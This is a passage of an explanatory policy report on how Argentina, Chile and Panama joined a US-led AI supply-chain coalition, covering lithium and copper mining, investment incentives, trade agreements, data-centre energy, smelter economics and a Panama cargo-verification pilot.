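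188,000 grams ÷ 0.6 grams per litre ÷ 0.5 = about 627,000 litres of brine

A plant making 40,000 tonnes a year would then pump about 25 billion litres of brine, and most of the water would evaporate. A newer method, direct lithium extraction, passes the brine through a material that captures the lithium, so the operator can return most of the liquid underground. This is much faster than evaporation, but it needs more energy and some fresh water to wash the lithium out.

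### RIGI, the regime for large investments

President Milei's main tool for attracting mining companies is RIGI, the Spanish abbreviation for the Incentive Regime for Large Investments. Congress passed it in 2024, two years before Argentina joined Pax Silica. It is open to projects worth more than $200 million in mining, energy, technology and some other sectors.

A company in RIGI pays 25% tax on its profits instead of the usual top rate of 35%. On an annual taxable profit of $400 million, that saves $40 million. The company can also deduct the cost of equipment faster and pay value-added tax to its suppliers with tax certificates, which helps during construction, before it earns anything.

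Under RIGI, a company can import machinery and parts duty-free, and after two or three years it pays no export duty either. The currency rules may matter even more to foreign investors. Argentine governments have often made exporters exchange their dollars for pesos at an official rate. RIGI lets companies keep a growing share of their export earnings in foreign currency, rising to all of it after three or four years of operation.

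These terms last for 30 years, and a company can take disputes to international arbitration. Argentine manufacturers objected that duty-free imports would undercut them. The law does require projects to plan to direct at least 20% of their supplier spending to local firms, but only if those firms can match market prices and quality.

By mid-August 2026, companies had submitted 44 projects worth almost $200 billion, according to Parise's *RIGI* (2026). The government had approved 21 of them, worth almost $50 billion. By early September, mining accounted for 12 approvals and $21 billion, according to Neuquén al Instante's *Minería concentra más de la mitad de los proyectos aprobados* (2026). The table lists some of the projects that are largest or most relevant to AI hardware and energy.

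| Project | Company | Planned product | Investment | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuña, San Juan | BHP and Lundin | Copper, gold, silver | $9.7 billion | July 2026 |
| Glencore copper project | Glencore | Copper, gold, silver, molybdenum | $6.4 billion | October 2026 |
| Los Azules, San Juan | McEwen Copper | Copper | $2.7 billion | 2025 |
| Rincón, Salta | Rio Tinto | Lithium carbonate | $2.7 billion | 2025 |
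| Tres Quebradas, Catamarca | LIEX, owned by China's Zijin | 40,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year | $709 million | By August 2026 |
| Sal de Oro, second stage | POSCO | 23,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year | $547 million | By August 2026 |
| Southern Energy, Río Negro | Group led by Pan American Energy | Liquefied natural gas | $6.9 billion at first approval | 2025 |

Vicuña is the country's largest mining project ever, according to *Argentina OKs US$9.7 Billion Vicuña Copper Mine in San Juan* (Martinez, 2026). Its owners could spend $18 billion over ten years. M24Digital's *El RIGI suma cinco proyectos y acelera nuevas inversiones* (2026) reported that the government expects the project to export about $2.6 billion a year. Approval settles a project's tax terms, but the company still has to raise the money and build the mine.

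Glencore plans to export 10.8 million tonnes of copper, gold and silver, according to La República's *Milei aprueba Rigi minero para Glencore con inversión de US$6.393 millones* (2026). That figure must refer to concentrate, because the same weight of pure copper would equal almost two-thirds of Argentina's copper reserves. Argentina currently has no large copper smelter, so plants abroad would turn the concentrate into metal.

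None of the mining companies in the table is based in the United States. RIGI is open to investors of any nationality, and one of its newest lithium projects belongs to a Chinese company. RIGI may bring in capital, as the government says, but that does not necessarily tie Argentina's minerals to Pax Silica.

### Two agreements with Washington

Argentina made its closer commitments to the United States in two agreements in February 2026, four months before it joined the coalition. The two governments signed the first, a framework on mining and processing critical minerals, in Washington on 4 February, according to Panorama Minero's *Argentina and the United States Sign Strategic Agreement* (2026). The framework covers finance, faster permits, geological information and recycling.

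Washington uses a standard text for such agreements, *Framework between the Government of the United States of America*, with a blank for the other country's name. The two sides intend to choose projects together and to provide "significant amounts in financing" within six months. They can support projects with loans, guarantees, equity or offtake agreements. They also intend to protect their markets with minimum prices, so that a sudden fall in Chinese prices does not bankrupt new mines.

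Each government is also expected to give the other advance notice when a mineral asset may come up for sale. The text is non-binding, depends on available funds, and lets either side leave with 30 days' notice. Argentina's version is probably very similar. *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026), in the Argentine Chamber of Deputies, includes a summary by opposition deputy María Teresa García that mentions the same kinds of finance, a price framework and early notice of projects. If Argentina's version also has the six-month target, the deadline passed on 4 August.

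The second text is a trade treaty, *Argentina – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026), known as ARTI. Quirno and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, signed it on 5 February. Argentina must let American companies mine, refine and export critical minerals on terms at least as good as those for Argentine investors. It also commits to fast-tracking eligible projects through RIGI, and says it intends to put the United States ahead of "market manipulating economies" as a partner for copper and lithium.

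The American commitment is weaker. The United States promises to work through its export and development banks "to consider supporting" investment in Argentina, which does not oblige them to lend. ARTI also bars Argentina from buying reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries", which it does not name.

Quirno said the deals did not stop China from investing, according to *Argentina trade deals with US do not box out China, minister says*. Argentina also has minerals agreements with the EU, France, Canada and the UAE. Unlike the framework, ARTI would be binding, but it had not entered into force by early September because Argentina had not ratified it.

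### The Buenos Aires forum

On 3 September the US Chamber of Commerce, its Argentine counterpart AmCham and the bank Citi held a forum in Buenos Aires to generate business from the minerals framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-Argentina Critical Minerals Forum* (2026) lists speakers from companies including Rio Tinto, Glencore, McEwen Copper and Vicuña, and from the San Jorge copper project in Mendoza. Lilac Solutions, which develops direct lithium extraction, also took part. The organisers did not name any project that would receive new American money.

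Neil Herrington of the US Chamber told the forum that the next phase should be judged by new projects, infrastructure and supply as well as agreements. There was little to report by that standard, as neither the organisers' statement nor Panorama Minero's *U.S. Deploys Financing Tools for Argentina's Critical Minerals* mentions a signed loan or offtake agreement.

US officials explained what support companies could apply for. The US Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies, drilling and tests of processing methods. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can provide finance and reduce investors' risk for more advanced projects. The Export-Import Bank can finance projects that involve American companies or supply chains. Brenda Quiroz Maday of the Trade and Development Agency gave the score as "Brazil six, Argentina one" and invited companies to change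 it.

The Export-Import Bank is also lending up to $10 billion to Project Vault, a $12 billion American stockpile of critical minerals. Project Vault could buy Argentine metal, but most of Argentina's copper will not be available for years.

### Energy and data centres

Argentina is a more dependable source of energy than of copper because it already produces oil and gas. Most of the growth in output comes from Vaca Muerta, a vast shale formation in Patagonia that helped raise national oil production above 800,000 barrels a day in 2025. Energy is now the country's second-largest export sector, after farming. Southern Energy plans to start exporting liquefied natural gas in 2027, and in December 2025 the German state-owned company SEFE agreed in outline to buy gas from it for eight years.

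The government also wants to use some of this energy at home to run AI data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt site in Patagonia costing up to $25 billion. Sur Energy would organise the power and construction, and OpenAI might buy the computing capacity. The letter does not commit either company to build the site.

The project was still a plan in September 2026, when *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* (Cawley, 2026) described it alongside proposals from Green Capital and FlexDomes for wind-powered sites of 120 to 3,000 megawatts. According to *Tech companies look to Argentina's windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers* (The Star, 2026), investors were still looking for locations and liked the cool climate, wind, shale gas and empty land.

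A 500-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 3% of Argentina's consumption. Patagonian wind farms produce about half of their maximum output on average, so the site would need around 1,000 megawatts of turbines, plus gas or batteries for calm days. S&P Global estimates that data centres contain 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so this one would contain 19,500 tonnes, almost four times what Argentina expects its advanced projects to produce in 2028.

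Transmission lines from Patagonia to Buenos Aires are already congested, which is a good reason to use the electricity locally. Data connections are a bigger problem because fibre lines are scarce in Patagonia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech eyes glacier-strewn Patagonia for building mega AI data centers*. The scarcity matters less for training an AI model, which can take weeks in one place, than for answering users on other continents without delay.

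### Water, consent and the provinces

The strongest local objections to lithium concern water. Indigenous communities around Salinas Grandes, a salt flat shared by Jujuy and Salta, fear that pumping brine will draw down the fresh water they and their animals need. They have long demanded a say before companies explore there, and in 2015 they wrote their own consultation procedure, *Kachi Yupi* ("Tracks of Salt"), which explains how to seek their consent.

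Brine is too salty to drink or to use on crops, as mining companies point out, but fresh water often lies beside it, and heavy pumping of either can affect the other. The plants also use fresh water directly. In March 2024 Catamarca's highest court stopped the province from issuing new permits in the Los Patos river area, near the Hombre Muerto salt flat, until it had studied the combined effects of all the projects. Román Guitián, an Indigenous leader, had brought the case. Direct extraction could reduce the damage, but only if operators control where the returned brine goes and limit their use of fresh water.

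Some communities near existing lithium plants in Jujuy have accepted agreements with the companies, which offer jobs in a poor region where work is scarce. Disagreements are often about who decides and who is paid, as well as whether to mine at all.

Copper mining faces a similar conflict over ice. Argentina's 2010 glacier law banned mining on glaciers and in the frozen ground around them, which stores water for the dry valleys below. The main mining provinces want the law to protect frozen ground only where it supplies water. Officials believe this change could bring in more than $30 billion of investment, according to Panorama Minero's *Mining and Geopolitics*. García objects that the government's reform would open sensitive areas to mining.

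The constitution gives the provinces original ownership of their natural resources. In another *Proyecto de Resolución* in the Chamber of Deputies, Deputy Maximiliano Ferraro therefore asked whether the government had consulted the provinces before joining Pax Silica. He also asked whether the texts were binding and whether Argentina would receive any of the $250 million Pax Fund. These are fair questions, though the Declaration does not transfer any minerals or rights over them.

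The governors have shown little resistance, and those of Catamarca, Jujuy, Mendoza and San Juan spoke at the September forum. They want the jobs and royalties, even though national law caps royalties at 3% of the mineral's value at the mine.

### Raw materials or industry?

García thinks Pax Silica and the minerals framework repeat an old pattern, in which Argentina exports raw materials and imports the technology made from them. She compares them with the earlier farm-export economy. Parlasur, the parliament of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, also responded to the framework. Its declaration, *Sobre la necesidad de resguardar la soberanía regional* (2026), calls for the protection of regional sovereignty and sustainable development.

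Federico Vaccarezza, an economist at the National University of La Plata, is more hopeful. He told Pollio that such an opportunity to enter the technology supply chain "rarely presents itself this way", but asked whether Argentina would supply only raw materials or also develop its knowledge economy. That sector, which includes software and business services, already exports about $10 billion a year, more than the whole mining industry. If joining Pax Silica brought Argentine programmers foreign customers, they could benefit more than miners.

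Supporters answer that the agreements explicitly cover processing. Silvana Giudici and fellow members of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies argue in a draft declaration that DFC loans and guarantees could attract private money for advanced processing plants. In the week of the accession, the chamber approved a "Super RIGI" with incentives for new industries.

García overstates her case on lithium, because Argentina already turns brine into a chemical before exporting it. Her case on copper is stronger, because smelting fees are so low that a company has little commercial reason to build a smelter in Argentina, and neither agreement requires it to. Panorama Minero points out that the country doesn't need to refine everything itself. A smelter in another Pax Silica country would also reduce dependence on China, though it would bring Argentina fewer jobs.

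### Will the policy outlast Milei?

RIGI's original deadline for new applications was July 2026, with one possible one-year extension, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno busca acelerar las inversiones de EEUU*. The government has used that extension, so RIGI should close to new applications in July 2027, three months before the next presidential election. A new president could decline to replace it when most of the copper mines would still be under construction.

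Companies that already have approval are better protected, because their terms last for 30 years and they could seek compensation if a later government broke them. They could still lose their mines, however, and wait years for compensation. Argentina took control of the oil company YPF from Spain's Repsol in 2012 and did not agree to pay about $5 billion for it until two years later.

The American agreements are easier to abandon. Either government can leave the standard minerals framework after 30 days and ARTI after six months. The Atlantic Council's *From alignment to action* (2026) argues that Washington needs to provide visible investment, infrastructure and local processing, and to work with people outside Buenos Aires. Otherwise, it argues, Argentines will conclude that the United States cannot deliver large, long-term investments while Chinese companies keep expanding. A processing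 plant or a power line in Catamarca would give the next president, whatever their politics, a practical reason to keep the partnership.

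## Chile's copper and lithium

Chile can offer Pax Silica far more metal than the other four Latin American members, but private companies mine about three-quarters of its copper. The state has more control over lithium, because companies generally need a contract with a public body to produce it.

### Why Kast's government joined

Chile's ambassador in Washington signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June 2026. Chile also joined the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, according to *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis for the Chilean security think tank AthenaLab.

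Three weeks earlier, at a seminar on 4 June, Foreign Minister Francisco Pérez Mackenna described security, trust and growth as the three main themes of his ministry's work and argued for a foreign policy that serves domestic growth, according to the organisers, CLAPES UC (2026). In April, when Chile and the United States signed a memorandum on minerals, the Miami Herald quoted him as saying that it would strengthen supply chains, "move toward greater value generation" and help to attract investment. The ministry therefore presented working with Washington to Chileans mainly as a way to attract foreign capital and process more minerals at home.

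AthenaLab recommended membership in May because Chile was supplying materials for AI without having access to the most advanced systems that depend on them. Amigo assumes that the government also joined in the hope of more certain access, though the Declaration's signatories promise only to try to provide it.

### What Chile produces

The table uses USGS estimates. The copper and lithium output figures are for 2025, and those for the two by-products are for 2024. The reserve figures are approximate.

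| Mineral | Annual output | Share of world output | Reserves | Main industrial uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5.3 million tonnes | 23% | 190 million tonnes | Wiring, motors, power grids |
| Lithium | 56,000 tonnes | 19% | 9 million tonnes | Rechargeable batteries |
| Molybdenum | 38,000 tonnes | 15% | 1.4 million tonnes | Strong, heat-resistant steel |
| Rhenium | 29 tonnes | Almost half | 1,300 tonnes | Turbine blades, refinery catalysts |

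At the current rate of mining, the copper reserves would last about 36 years, though exploration usually adds to them. Estimates of Chile's share of the world's lithium reserves range from about a third (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) to about 40% (The Deep Dive, *Chile U-Turns On Copper, Lithium As New President Aligns With Trump*). The lower figure is closer to recent USGS data, because discoveries elsewhere have reduced Chile's share. China overtook Chile as the second-largest lithium producer in 2025, although Free Malaysia Today's *New Chilean govt signs agreement with US on critical minerals* (2026) still gives Chile that rank.

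Molybdenum and rhenium come from the same ore as much of Chile's copper. Mines separate a molybdenum mineral from the copper concentrate, and a plant then roasts the mineral and captures the rhenium that escapes with the hot gas. Adding a few per cent of rhenium to a nickel alloy helps a turbine blade keep its shape under great heat and stress. Most rhenium goes into jet engines, but some gas turbines in power stations use it too, and data-centre developers have been ordering many of those turbines. Chilean rhenium therefore makes a small contribution to AI's energy supply, and it is harder to replace than copper.

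Chile might also produce rare earths one day. Aclara Resources wants to revive a stalled $130 million project in clay that contains dysprosium and terbium, two metals whose export China controls. In November 2026 the company recruited Lisa Kenna to lead its geopolitical strategy. Kenna, a former US ambassador, spent nine years at the CIA and reported directly to Marco Rubio in her last post (T13, *Ex embajadora y ex oficial de la CIA asumirá cargo ejecutivo clave*, 2026).

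### Who controls the copper

Chile nationalised its large copper mines in 1971, and the state company Codelco still runs them. Codelco produces about 1.3 million tonnes of copper a year, a quarter of Chile's total. The Deep Dive puts its debt at more than $20 billion and reports that it must give the state 70% of its profits, leaving little to reinvest. Codelco has to spend heavily just to maintain production, because its old mines are getting deeper and their ore is getting poorer.

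Private companies mine the rest. BHP operates Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, and owns it with Rio Tinto and a group of Japanese investors. Anglo American, Glencore and Chile's Antofagasta Minerals also have large operations. The Chilean state owns the minerals in the ground, but a company with a mining concession owns what it extracts and can sell it to anyone. Large producers pay company tax and, since 2024, a royalty of 1% of copper sales plus a share of operating profit that rises with the profit margin.

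### The special status of lithium

In 1979 the military government reserved lithium for the state because of its possible use in nuclear weapons. Companies can no longer get ordinary concessions for it, though a few from before the change still exist. The state can produce lithium itself or through its own companies, or it can give a private company a special operating contract, known by the Spanish abbreviation CEOL.

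Almost all of Chile's lithium comes from one salt flat, the Salar de Atacama, where the development agency Corfo holds the mining rights. Corfo leased them to Chile's SQM and to Albemarle, a North Carolina company that was producing lithium in Chile long before Pax Silica existed.

SQM's lease was due to end in 2030, but in December 2025 Codelco and SQM completed a joint venture, NovaAndino Litio, which will operate until 2060. Codelco owns half of it plus one share, but SQM will lead its management through the end of 2030. The state expects to receive about 70% of the operating margin on the venture's additional output through 2030, and 85% from 2031. China's Tianqi Lithium, a large shareholder in SQM, tried to stop the deal in court.

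Phenomenal World (2025) describes President Boric's approach as particularly assertive, with the state involved throughout the lithium industry. Kast's mining minister, Daniel Mas, wants private companies to lead and expects this to speed up projects. The government aims to more than double lithium production, according to La República's *Chile buscará impulsar nuevos proyectos de litio para más que duplicar producción* (2026).

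Chile's first lithium operating contract with a private company, signed in August 2026, is for a small project. The company will invest $70 million to recover lithium from old waste at its El Águila plant in Arica, according to CNN Chile's *Chile firma primer CEOL con privados y proyecta inversión* (2026). 24 Horas' *Chile firma primer contrato para producir litio a partir de residuos mineros* (2026) gives the expected output as up to 20,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate. This is probably the project's total output rather than its annual output, since POSCO's project in Argentina will cost $547 million for 23,000 tonnes a year. Chile already produces about 300,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent a year.

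Policy has changed less than it may seem. Suina Chahuán Kim, the outgoing deputy mining minister, told S&P Global (2026) that Boric's ministry had also made new investment in copper and lithium an early priority.

### What the government can promise a partner

These rules limit what Kast could offer the United States. He cannot tell BHP where to sell its copper, and an export ban or quota would conflict with Chile's trade agreements with both the United States and China. The government appoints part of Codelco's board and could encourage the company to sign an offtake agreement with an American buyer. But the directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, so they could easily justify a sale at the market price but would find it hard to justify a discount for a friendly government.

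Kast has more freedom with lithium. The state can choose the companies that receive new contracts, set conditions on production and use its half of NovaAndino. But the leases and the joint venture run for decades, and breaking them would be expensive. Promises about future projects are the most realistic, such as faster permits, geological data and a fair chance for American bidders.

### From concentrate to cathode

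Chile produces copper in two ways, depending on the ore. Oxide ore, usually found near the surface, needs no smelter. Mines pile it up and sprinkle it with sulphuric acid, which dissolves the copper. Chemicals then separate the copper from the liquid, and an electric current deposits it as cathodes, sheets of metal more than 99.99% pure.

Sulphide ore takes longer:

1. The mine grinds the ore and mixes it with water, chemicals and air. Copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise, forming a concentrate that is 25–30% copper.
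2. A smelter melts the concentrate at over 1,200°C and removes most of the iron and sulphur. A plant turns the sulphur gas into sulphuric acid.
3. Workers cast the metal, now over 99% pure, into thick plates called anodes.
4. A refinery hangs the anodes in an acid bath and passes a current through it. The copper moves to the cathodes, while gold, silver and tellurium sink to the bottom as sludge.

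Many Chilean mines stop after the first processing step and ship the concentrate abroad. When the concentrate is 27% copper, they ship 3.7 tonnes of it for every tonne of copper.

Chile's oxide ore is running out, so mines that used to make their own cathodes increasingly produce concentrate. They also have little reason to build their own smelters, because the 2026 benchmark smelting fee is zero.

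Chile's smelters are old, costly and often unpopular. Codelco closed the furnace at Ventanas in 2023 after decades of pollution and repeated poisonings of nearby residents. The state mining company ENAMI suspended its loss-making Paipote smelter in 2024. Chile requires smelters to capture at least 95% of their sulphur and arsenic, which is reasonable but expensive for plants designed before the rule existed.

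### What a new smelter would cost

In November 2025 Codelco and Glencore agreed to study a new smelter in the Antofagasta region. It would process 1.5 million tonnes of concentrate a year and cost $1.5–2 billion. Codelco would supply up to 800,000 tonnes a year for at least a decade.

Suppose that the plant costs $2 billion and its owners borrow the whole sum at 8% over 20 years. They would have to pay about $200 million a year before buying any electricity or paying any wages. At the 2024 benchmark, the mines' fees would have come to about $190 million:

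- **Smelting:** 1.5 million tonnes × $80 per tonne = $120 million
- **Refining:** about 890 million pounds of copper × 8 cents per pound = about $71 million

The fees would bring in nothing at the 2026 benchmark, so the plant's income would come mainly from sulphuric acid, precious metals and any copper it recovered beyond the amount it paid for. It would make about 1.3 million tonnes of acid a year, so each $100 in the price per tonne would bring in about $130 million a year. Chile's oxide mines buy acid, which gives a local smelter an advantage, but they will need less as their ore runs out.

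A new smelter could also specialise in high-arsenic concentrate, which is common in northern Chile. China does not allow imports of concentrate with more than 0.5% arsenic, so mines have to blend or treat material above that limit. They might pay a Chilean plant to take it instead. The plant would need a safe place to store the arsenic permanently, a port, reliable power and acceptance from its neighbours.

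The $200 million annual payment needed to make the project viable is about $500 per tonne of copper produced, or only 4% of a price of $13,000. Buyers who wanted a supply outside China could cover it by paying that much extra under a long contract. If the United States spent all of the Pax Fund's $250 million in Chile, it would pay for an eighth of the construction cost.

### Processing lithium

Chile processes its lithium further. After the sun has concentrated the brine at the Salar de Atacama, trucks take it to chemical plants near the city of Antofagasta, where SQM and Albemarle turn it into lithium carbonate. SQM also makes lithium hydroxide there, which some batteries need. Both companies sell most of their output in Asia.

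Chile has tried for years to attract the next stage of production, battery materials. Corfo's contracts require SQM and Albemarle to reserve up to a quarter of their output, at a favourable price, for manufacturers that build plants in Chile. In 2023 the agency chose two Chinese companies, BYD and Tsingshan, but lithium prices then collapsed and neither built its factory. Cheap lithium did not make up for Chile's distance from battery assembly plants. An American or Korean company would face the same problem unless it also had a guaranteed buyer.

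### Agreements with Washington

Chile and the United States have agreed several texts since Kast took office, most of them before or outside Pax Silica.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Joint declaration on critical minerals | Regular consultations |
| 20 April | Memorandum on critical minerals | Cooperation from exploration to processing |
| 26 June | Pax Silica Declaration and Joint Statement | Shared aims for AI supply chains and regulation |
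| September | Shield of the Americas declaration | Investment reviews, mineral supply, digital infrastructure |
| December | Three customs and border agreements | Exchange of data on shipping containers |

Under the March text, the governments work on supply chains, priority projects, recycling and finance, according to The Rio Times (2026). Pitts, writing in the mining magazine Skillings, notes that the text is a diplomatic framework without supply contracts. As of early December, there was no known American government loan or offtake agreement for Chilean copper or lithium since the June signature.

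In September, during Kast's trip to the United Nations, his government endorsed a broader text, a joint declaration of the Shield of the Americas. The participants will look at ways to review investments, protect mineral supply chains and promote rules for suppliers of digital infrastructure, according to Cooperativa's *Escudo de las Américas va más allá de la seguridad* (2026). These aims overlap with Pax Silica's. The December agreements are mainly about crime and migration, though the exchange of container data described in CNN Chile's *Chile y EE.UU. firman tres acuerdos de seguridad aduanera y fronteriza* (2026) might also help officials track sensitive goods.

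In August, Chile also signed a declaration with Argentina, Bolivia and Peru that promotes the four countries as a strategic source of critical minerals, according to CNN Chile's *Chile firma con Argentina, Bolivia y Perú declaración conjunta sobre minerales críticos* (2026). Chile and Peru alone mine 35% of the world's copper. If the four countries negotiated with Washington together, they would have more bargaining power than any of them has alone.

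### American copper tariffs

Since 1 August 2025 the United States has charged a 50% tariff on pipes, wire and other semi-finished copper goods. President Trump exempted cathodes and concentrate, the forms in which Chile sells nearly all of its copper, so the tariff did little direct damage to Chilean mines. Many Chileans had feared worse when Trump first announced a 50% duty on copper.

Trump's order exempted cathodes but told the commerce secretary to report by 30 June 2026, four days after Chile joined Pax Silica, on whether to tax refined copper at 15% from 2027 and 30% from 2028. At a copper price of $13,000 a tonne, a 15% tariff would add $1,950. American buyers would probably pay much of that, because Chile supplies more than two-thirds of their refined copper imports and they could not replace it quickly. Tariffs were still causing tension between the two governments in September,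 according to CNN Chile's *Ministro Pérez Mackenna* (2026).

A US tariff on copper cathodes but not on concentrate would make it harder for Chile to process more of its copper at home, as it hopes to do. The tariff would encourage companies to ship concentrate to smelters in the United States and make a new smelter in Antofagasta even harder to finance. The United States could support Pax Silica's aim of more refining outside China by promising not to impose tariffs on Chilean cathodes.

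### Data centres and cables

Chile's other contribution is computing. Google has run a data centre near Santiago since 2015, Microsoft opened a group of them in 2025, and Amazon has promised to invest more than $4 billion. Garip's *Chile Has Bold Tech Ambitions* also describes new Chilean language models and a $10 million supercomputing project in the Atacama Desert. But most of the large centres provide ordinary cloud services and are far smaller than the American sites that train the leading AI models.

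Chile's main attraction is its clean electricity. Rehner, Atienza and colleagues describe northern Chile's conditions for solar and wind power as exceptional. The country produces so much at midday that it had to waste about 6 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than a 500-megawatt data centre uses in a year. But the surplus is mostly in the north and available only by day, while most data centres are around Santiago and run all night, so they need batteries or new power lines to use it. A planned line from the desert to the Santiago area would carry up to 3,000 megawatts.

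Water has been the most contentious issue. In 2024 an environmental court partly overturned the permit for a second Google data centre in Santiago because officials had not properly considered the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google then decided to redesign the centre with air cooling, which uses much less water but more electricity.

Chile also needs good data connections to other countries. Google's Curie cable already links it to California and Panama, and Google is now working with a Chilean state firm on the Humboldt cable, which will run almost 15,000 kilometres from Valparaíso to Sydney. Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promoted the Humboldt project under Boric, so it is not a result of Pax Silica either. A separate proposal for a cable to China has caused a dispute with Washington.

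### Criticism at home

Most of the political argument has been about minerals and the Shield of the Americas, with Pax Silica as one part of a wider move towards Washington. In October the Chamber of Deputies voted 71 to 57, with eight abstentions, for a resolution from the left-wing Frente Amplio asking the government to protect Chile's sovereignty in its minerals talks with the United States. According to Esquivel Sarría's report for Cuba's state news agency, *Piden al gobierno chileno proteger la soberanía en trato con EEUU* (2026), the resolution's supporters oppose regulated prices and any limit on sales to other countries, especially China. They also want any new agreement to include technology transfer, a role for local suppliers and reinvestment of profits in research.

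Their objection to regulated prices, such as the minimum prices in Washington's standard minerals framework, makes commercial sense. Chile produces lithium more cheaply than most of its rivals, and a minimum price would help those rivals stay in business. The resolution does not bind the president, however.

In the Senate, the Socialist Juan Luis Castro complained of "a political and economic alignment" that had not gone through Congress. The Communist Claudia Pascual accused the foreign ministry of talking only about crime when the Shield declaration also covers economics. Some former foreign ministers, whom Pérez Mackenna consulted a week before the trip to New York, had also expressed reservations, but the government went ahead, according to Latorre (2026), in *Adhesión al Escudo de las Américas de Trump se toma gira*.

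Pérez Mackenna answered that the Shield text is a political declaration and does not need Congress's approval. He told deputies that nobody had signed it, according to Cooperativa's *Canciller y el Escudo de las Américas* (2026). He reminded them that Chile had spent years in The Hague defending the difference between a declaration and a treaty. Bolivia had argued there that past Chilean statements created a duty to negotiate Bolivian access to the sea, and in 2018 the International Court of Justice ruled for Chile.

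The same defence works for Pax Silica, which is also non-binding even though Chile's ambassador did sign the text. But the defence covers only the legal complaint. A government can change a country's direction through a series of non-binding texts, and Congress has good reason to want to debate that.

Other critics doubt the economic benefits. A legal expert quoted in Plusmining's *More questions than answers* (2026) called signing the March declaration "the easy step" and asked whether Chile would add value or just export more of the same ore. But Álvaro Merino, head of the consultancy Núcleo Minero, expected the declaration to help build secure supply chains. Deputy Ñanco has proposed a law that would let the state restrict or reject foreign investments in strategic minerals, according to El Ciudadano's *Chilean Lawmaker Ñanco Introduces Bill to Safeguard Critical Minerals and Rare Earths*.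 Such a law could apply to American as well as Chinese buyers.

Amigo supports membership but doubts that it guarantees anything. He cites the June order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, though he wrongly places it after Chile's signature. He wants Chile to ask for advance notice of any future suspension, negotiate guaranteed access directly with Washington, and assess freely available Chinese models on their merits. Chile can reasonably ask Washington for notice and access because it supplies metals the United States needs, but the government's limited control over their sale weakens its position.

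## Panama and the system for verifying AI cargo

The Panama pilot is the most concrete project connected with the five accessions. The State Department plans to spend up to $50 million on a system that would help customs officers, first in Panama and later elsewhere, check where AI-related cargo came from and who has handled it. Shippers that passed the checks would get their goods through customs faster. By early December 2026 the department had published a detailed plan and taken applications, but had not announced who would build the system.

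The project's official title is the Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project, and the trade corridor it is supposed to create is called the Silicon Highway. Jewish Insider reported that at the June summit Helberg also presented PaxPass, an application for moving "the critical goods that power the AI economy". The funding notice describes the system without using the name PaxPass, but the two are probably the same, and Bean treats them that way.

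Helberg told Bloomberg that Washington chose Panama after his visit in May because the country was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. The canal is another good reason, since it carries about 3% of the world's maritime trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Panama Relations* (2026). In the 2025 financial year, nearly 70% of its cargo by weight was going to or from the United States. About 40% of American container traffic, worth some $270 billion a year, passes through the canal.

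### The terms of the funding

The State Department set out these terms in funding notice DFOP0019193:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Money | About $50 million in total, if funds are available |
| Awards | One to three, of $1 million to $50 million each |
| Applicants | US companies, non-profit organisations and universities |
| Length | 24 months, or 36 with a very strong justification |
| Application deadline | 20 August 2026 |
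| Planned start | 30 September 2026 |
| Date for telling unsuccessful applicants | By 30 November 2026 |

The $50 million must cover both phases, according to the State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants. Phase 1 is the pilot in Panama, and Phase 2 would extend the system to other countries. The department expects to choose those countries about 12 months after work begins, if Phase 1 succeeds. It asked applicants to propose a fixed budget for Panama and an estimate for Phase 2, so Panama's share is not yet public.

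The money comes from the Pax Fund, and more precisely from a technology-security fund that Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. In its announcement of 12 August, which PYMNTS quotes, the department said it "seeks to commit" the sum while working with Congress. It had therefore not yet committed anything. (Bean gives the amount as $50 billion, which must be a misprint.)

An American organisation would receive the cash, while Panama would receive the software and training. Foreign companies can take part if the department approves them. The department intends to stay closely involved and approve each stage of the work before the next begins.

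A panel of experts scores each application out of 100, but Helberg makes the final decision. Oddly, applicants get five of the ten points for showing that the system will last if they contribute at least $25,000 of their own or someone else's money, though $25,000 is only 0.05% of a $50 million budget. A larger contribution earns no more points.

### No announced winner

The department allowed 41 days between the deadline and the planned start for scoring the applications and negotiating an agreement. On 30 November the State Department's page on the federal grants website still listed the opportunity as closed and named no recipient. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026), published three days later, listed the recipient's identity among the unanswered questions.

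There is no public evidence that anyone has begun installing or testing the system in Panama, though the department may have signed an agreement without announcing it. If the project starts on time, the department would choose the Phase 2 countries around the end of September 2027, and the award would end a year later. A delay of more than a few months would extend the final stage past January 2029, when a new US president takes office.

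### From paperwork to the "Fast Lane"

The system would begin with shipping documents. The notice names three kinds of American filing: the importer security filing, which gives the buyer, seller, manufacturer and origin of sea cargo; a similar filing for air cargo; and the electronic manifest, which lists what a ship or aircraft is carrying. Companies could add commercial invoices. An AI system would compare the documents, score each shipment and alert customs, tax and port authorities to anything unusual, such as a crate that weighs too little for its declared contents. The American filings mostly concern goods bound for the United States, so Panama would need equivalent data for cargo going elsewhere.

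Even good software would raise many false alarms, because smuggling is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 shipments are illegal, and that the system catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. Customs officers would get about 209 alerts, of which 200 would be false. They could still inspect 209 shipments instead of 10,000, but an alert should lead to an inspection and not directly to a penalty. The notice's description of the system includes no procedure for a shipper to challenge a bad score.

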